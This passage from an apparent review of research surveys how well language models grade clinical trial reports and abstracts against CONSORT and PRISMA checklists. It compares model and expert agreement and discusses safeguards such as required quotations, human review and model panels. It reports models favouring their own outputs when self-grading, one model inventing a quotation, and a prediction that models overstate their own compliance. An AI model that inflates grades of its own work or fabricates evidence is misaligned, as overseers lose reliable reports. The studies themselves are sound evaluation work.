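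The hardest item was reporting the criteria for which data, such as scans, the AI tool could receive. The models averaged 48.8% accuracy on it, about the same as guessing. The study doesn't show how many omissions the models caught. Luo and colleagues report a measure called recall, but they define it as precision, the share of a model's positive findings that are correct.

### Grading abstracts

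Abstracts should be easier to grade than full reports because they contain much less text. They are also closer in length to a model's summary. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) used 139 abstracts that experts had already scored against CONSORT for Abstracts. Of these, 99 came from trials on preventing depression in young people, and the other 40 were the COVID-19 abstracts from an audit described earlier. The researchers turned each checklist item into one or more yes-or-no questions.

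The best open model tested, Mixtral-8x22B, reached 85% accuracy after seeing five worked examples with explanations. Omissions were common in these abstracts, but a grader that always answered "no" would have done much worse, scoring 70% on the depression questions and 52% on the COVID-19 questions. However, Mixtral did best mainly on items that nearly always had the same answer, such as blinding and allocation concealment.

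Laï-king and Paroubek examined 50 items the model had wrongly accepted and 50 it had wrongly rejected. Most errors came from misunderstanding the question. In one case, the abstract gave a confidence interval for the recovery rate but never named the primary outcome. The model identified this omission but still gave credit for the precision of the primary result. The researchers think more exact definitions would help, since some questions could confuse a human grader too.

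### Disagreement between models

A paper's compliance score can depend heavily on which model grades it. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, had three models score 20 immunology trials on 37 subpoints, with half points for partial reporting. The trials averaged 80.8% from ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five of the papers met at least 90% of the checklist in ChatGPT-4o's grading, but none did in the other two models' grading.

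Agreement on individual subpoints was also weak, with kappas between 0.31 and 0.49. The models disagreed most on the items covering why the trial ended, how similar the treatments looked to patients, and how many participants dropped out. Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring rule, which gave zero to any subpoint that a model judged not applicable. If a trial ran to its planned end, one model could give the first item full marks and another could give it zero, even if both had interpreted the paper correctly.

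The models gave nearly identical average scores for background, objectives and interpretation. This agreement doesn't show that the interpretation scores are correct, since human auditors have also passed almost every paper on that item. Tsybulnik and colleagues had no human ratings of the 20 trials, so they could not determine which model was most accurate.

In *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines*, Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025) had four chatbots score 20 systematic reviews on PRISMA 2020, the counterpart of CONSORT for such reviews. Experts had found average adherence of 61%, while the chatbots' averages ranged from 84% to 91%. The chatbots overrated the worst-reported reviews the most, which makes good and bad reports harder to tell apart. The gap was smaller on PRIOR, a checklist for overviews of reviews, where the chatbots' averages ranged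 from 63% to 71% and the experts' average was 57%. All the reviews and overviews concerned acupuncture, and some of the experts' judgments may have been too strict. But a developer who relied on these chatbots would probably miss many omissions.

### How well people agree

Human experts are also an imperfect standard. For the depression abstracts, the original assessors had a kappa of 1.00 on whether the abstract gave a registration number and 0.95 on the numbers randomized, but only 0.49 on the method of randomization and 0.38 on trial design. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite an older study of full reports in which two trained reviewers had a kappa of 0.53 on allocation concealment. In the CONSORT-AI study, the two sets of human ratings had a kappa of 0.65.

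Some of the disagreement between a model and its human reference may thus come from errors in the reference, especially on methodological items. Such errors probably don't explain the results of He and colleagues, whose best model reached a kappa of only 0.28 against experts who had resolved their disagreements. To test a model on summaries, a developer could avoid the problem by taking a complete abstract and deleting one item at a time, so that the correct verdict on each version is known without asking an expert.

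### Giving the grader the right answer

The closest evidence on checking against a source comes from grading school exams. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had inexpensive versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The grading instructions included the official answer for most questions, and the exam board's scoring criteria where it had published them.

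For 12 of the questions, Lin then removed parts of the graders' instructions. Removing the detailed criteria barely changed the graders' reliability (0.88 with the criteria and 0.89 without, where 1 is perfect). When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7% of full marks.

When a trial summary is graded, the trial report would serve as the official answer. Lin's result suggests that a grader should have the report even for items that seem to need only the summary. The comparison has limits, since an official answer is usually short and a trial report is long. The grader must first find the right passage, and models often get this step wrong when they confuse the random sequence with its concealment.

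### Models that grade their own work

Using the same model as writer and grader is convenient, but the model may grade its own work too leniently. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as graders on items for which a program could determine the correct verdict, such as whether a response contained any commas. The researchers calculated how often each model passed an item that its own response had failed, and divided this by the rate for responses from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favoritism.

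On instruction-following tasks, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1. The bias was clearer on programming tasks, where GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failed item if the code was its own. However, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on these tasks were correct, so the ratio compares two small error rates and makes the bias sound worse than it is.

GPT-5 scored its own answers to HealthBench's medical questions about 4 points higher than a majority vote of five models did. This bias affected items that penalize unwanted content more than items that reward content. For trial summaries, self-grading would therefore be riskiest on items that require something to be absent, such as the rule against claiming a benefit from a null result. But Lin found no sign that graders favored their own model family, perhaps because the graders usually had an official answer or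 because the models were newer.

Of the experiments on trial abstracts, the one by Abiola and colleagues comes closest to self-grading. GPT-4o scored its own rewrites, but nobody checked those scores against experts' scores.

Prediction 3 was that models would declare more compliance than they achieve. None of these studies compared a model's checklist for its own summary with an independent grader's, so the prediction is untested for summaries. The results on self-preference make it plausible, but most of them cover only false passes, and a model could wrongly fail its own summary just as often. In a proper test, the grader should not see the model's declarations, because they could mislead it, as authors' justifications misled the assistant that Goldberg and colleagues tested.

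### Quotations and human checks

One safeguard is to require the grader to quote the passage that satisfies each item, so that a program can search the text for the quotation and reject the verdict if it's missing. In the study by Laï-king and Paroubek, the model credited an abstract's title with the word "randomized" and quoted an ending that the title didn't have. A text search would have caught this, and the researchers suggest such a control for invented quotations.

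A grader can quote a real sentence that doesn't support its judgment. For example, a sentence about the random sequence, quoted as proof of concealment, would pass the text search. Luo and colleagues found no invented quotations, but GPT-4's excerpts differed from the human ones in 29 of the 41 trials. The study required an exact match, so some of GPT-4's excerpts may have been equally good. To check faithfulness, the grader would need to quote both the summary and the source, so that a person or another model could compare the two passages. None of these studies compared grading with and without quotations, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

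Quotations also can't prove that something is missing. Jeon and Lee (2025), in *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities*, had two versions of Google's Gemma model extract sentences for CONSORT items from 50 trial reports. They included only items that experts had found in the text, so the experiment did not test whether the models could recognize omissions. Both models were overconfident, but the test may exaggerate this because the models received at most 10,000 characters of each paper, and some of the sentences they had to find may have been cut off.

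Confidence ratings were more useful in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues. Decisions that the model rated as medium confidence were far less reliable than those it rated as high confidence, and it rated none as low confidence. A developer could send the medium-confidence decisions to a person, but would first have to test whether the ratings predict reliability for the chosen model.

A person could also review only the items that a model flags as missing. By the figures in the table above, they would review 21 of every 100 items with Gemini and find nearly all the omissions, or nine with Claude and find about half. He et al. suggest that models clear the well-reported items so that experts can concentrate on the rest. This is safe only if few of the cleared items are missing from the paper, and with Claude about 7% would be.

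Several models can also grade together. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. In the study of 20 immunology trials, averaging three models' scores raised reliability from 0.46 to 0.72. But the models on a panel can all be too lenient, as all four chatbots were when they scored the systematic reviews, so someone still has to compare a sample of the panel's verdicts with the texts.
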